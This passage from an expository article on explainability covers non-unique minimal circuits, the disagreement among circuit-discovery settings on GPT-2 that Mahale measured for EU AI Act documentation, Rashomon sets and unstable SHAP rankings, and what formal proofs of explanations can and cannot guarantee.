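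Requiring a circuit to be exact and have no superfluous parts doesn't guarantee that it is unique either. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the example of a network with two yes/no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components combined with "exclusive or". Its output always equals x₂.

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ xor x₂ | x₁ xor x₂ | 0 |

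Component 1 alone gives the right output. So do components 2 and 4 together, because x₁ cancels out. In total, there are five minimal circuits: {1}, {2,4}, {2,5}, {3,4} and {3,5}.

The example also shows that adding a component can break a circuit, whereas fixing an extra feature never undoes the guarantee of an abductive explanation. Here {1} works, {1,2} does not, and {1,2,3} works again. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore stop at {1,2,3}, because removing any single component breaks the circuit, even though removing both 2 and 3 leaves a circuit that works.

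### From a circuit to a regulatory statement

Language models have too many circuits for researchers to test them all, so they use approximate searches that have many adjustable settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts who chose different but defensible settings would reach the same conclusion. Mahale's practical concern was the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that includes the system's general logic. The Act doesn't mention circuits, but a provider might use them as evidence.

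The model was GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and the task was to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Ben had lunch, Ben gave a book to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, took every option from a published implementation, and registered the plan before running the main experiment. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the rule for setting its size. The other 7,561 did, and a fixed program turned each of those circuits into a statement about which layers of the model were most involved and how widely the behaviour was spread.

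The program produced nine different statements. If n_c combinations lead to statement c and N is the total number of combinations, the chance that two randomly chosen combinations disagree is

1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the total, attributed the behaviour to early layers and described it as distributed. The next, with 28.5%, attributed it to late layers and described it as sparse. Mahale proposes that a provider should file such a statement only if it accounts for at least 80% of the defensible combinations, or 90% or 95% under stricter versions of the rule. A simpler statement for people affected by a decision had only two possible versions, but it still differed for 39.5% of pairs.

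The table shows how often two combinations would still disagree if all analysts agreed on one of the choices.

| Choice | Options that ran | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure a circuit's quality | 4 | 59.4% |
| How to switch off the rest of the model | 7 | 70.1% |
| Which objective the search uses | 6 | 70.2% |
| How to set the circuit's size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Which altered prompts to compare with | 4 | 70.9% |
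| How to word the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Which random sample of prompts to use | 5 | 73.1% |

The random sample hardly matters, so averaging over more runs would not solve this problem. Circuit size matters much more. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits with equal numbers of connections, disagreement fell to 27.1%. It was 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the searches give some information about where the behaviour is located.

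Not all of these disagreements are between equally true answers. Some arise because the settings measure different things. One measure of quality is how well a circuit works alone, and another is how much damage removing it does, much as abductive and contrastive explanations answer different questions about a decision. Other disagreements involve circuits that copy the model poorly. Circuits with only ten connections account for a third of the statements, and they got about half of the test sentences right. The experiment covers only one model and task, though Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on a second model, Pythia-160m.

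### Equally accurate models with different reasons

SHAP and circuit searches both start from one trained model, but a lender could often have trained another that is about as accurate. Researchers call a set of such models a Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026) note in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* that choosing among these models on performance alone is arbitrary, yet the choice can affect fairness and explanations.

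Suppose that everyone in a lender's records with a high income also has high savings, and vice versa. One model could approve people based only on income and another only on savings, and the two would agree on every past applicant. For an applicant with both, the only abductive explanation is {income} under the first model and {savings} under the second. Each explanation is provably correct for its own model.

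*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP scores of models that made the same predictions. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Rankings agreed much more between models of the same type than between models of different types. In one example, a tree-based model and a linear model both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the tree-based model gives the most weight to prior convictions and the linear model to age.

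Formal explanations would remove some of this disagreement. If two classifiers return the same class for every possible input, they have the same abductive explanations, because sufficiency depends only on the predicted class. Their SHAP scores can still differ if SHAP is applied to the numerical output behind the class. But agreement on a dataset doesn't imply agreement on every possible input, as the income and savings models show.

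Even models of the same type can rank features differently when the features are closely related. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports on 50 models trained on the same breast cancer data. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.98, one of perimeter and one of area, swapped places in the SHAP ranking 48% of the time. The paper describes each ranking as faithful to its own model, so better estimates would not settle which measurement matters more. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, retraining the model generally changed explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the two smaller datasets, and less on the two larger ones.

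A lender could exploit this by picking a model for the explanation it supports, with no loss of accuracy, which *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls "explanation hackability". Applicants can also lose out when nobody intends it. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), changes that would reverse one model's decision often fail to reverse that of an equally good model, so Dana could follow the lender's advice and still be refused by its next model.

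### What a proof removes and what it leaves

For a given model, a proof removes estimation error, because a set of features either passes the sufficiency check or fails it, whatever the random seed. Heuristic tools don't guarantee this, as Anchor's wrong explanations showed. But estimating feature scores from an incomplete list of formal explanations brings the error back.

Before the proof starts, analysts still decide which inputs are possible and what counts as a feature. Once they agree on these choices, the complete list of explanations is the same whatever software they use.

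A decision can have several true explanations even when each one is proved. They are easier to deal with than conflicting SHAP rankings because they can all be true at once. If two SHAP runs disagree about the leading feature, at most one matches the exact scores for a given background dataset, unless the two features tie for first.

A proof also does not help with the choice between equally accurate models, since it applies only to the model the program examined. An auditor who suspects that a lender chose its model for its explanations would have to investigate how the lender trained and selected it.

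The main advantage of the other methods is that they work on much larger models. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but it has about 124 million parameters, over 100,000 times as many as the largest network in Ignatiev and colleagues' timing experiment. Solvers have explained thousands of decisions by boosted trees in seconds each, so *ReasonX* (2026) is too pessimistic when it describes formal explanations as practical only for some kinds of decision tree. But no solver comes close to proving what a set of features guarantees in a large language model.

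There are partial ways around this limit. Hadad and colleagues used a neural network verifier to find circuits in image classifiers that provably stay close to the full network's output for all inputs within a small distance of given images. Circuits from sampling-based methods stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input. *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) mentions another approach, which is to use a random forest as a stand-in for the original model and compute formal explanations of the forest. The guarantee then covers only the forest, so an explanation can be false of the original model wherever the two disagree.

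Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the range of results for models that no solver can handle. For the applicant whom the network rated a bad risk with 94% probability, this range would show that no feature was reliably among the top three.
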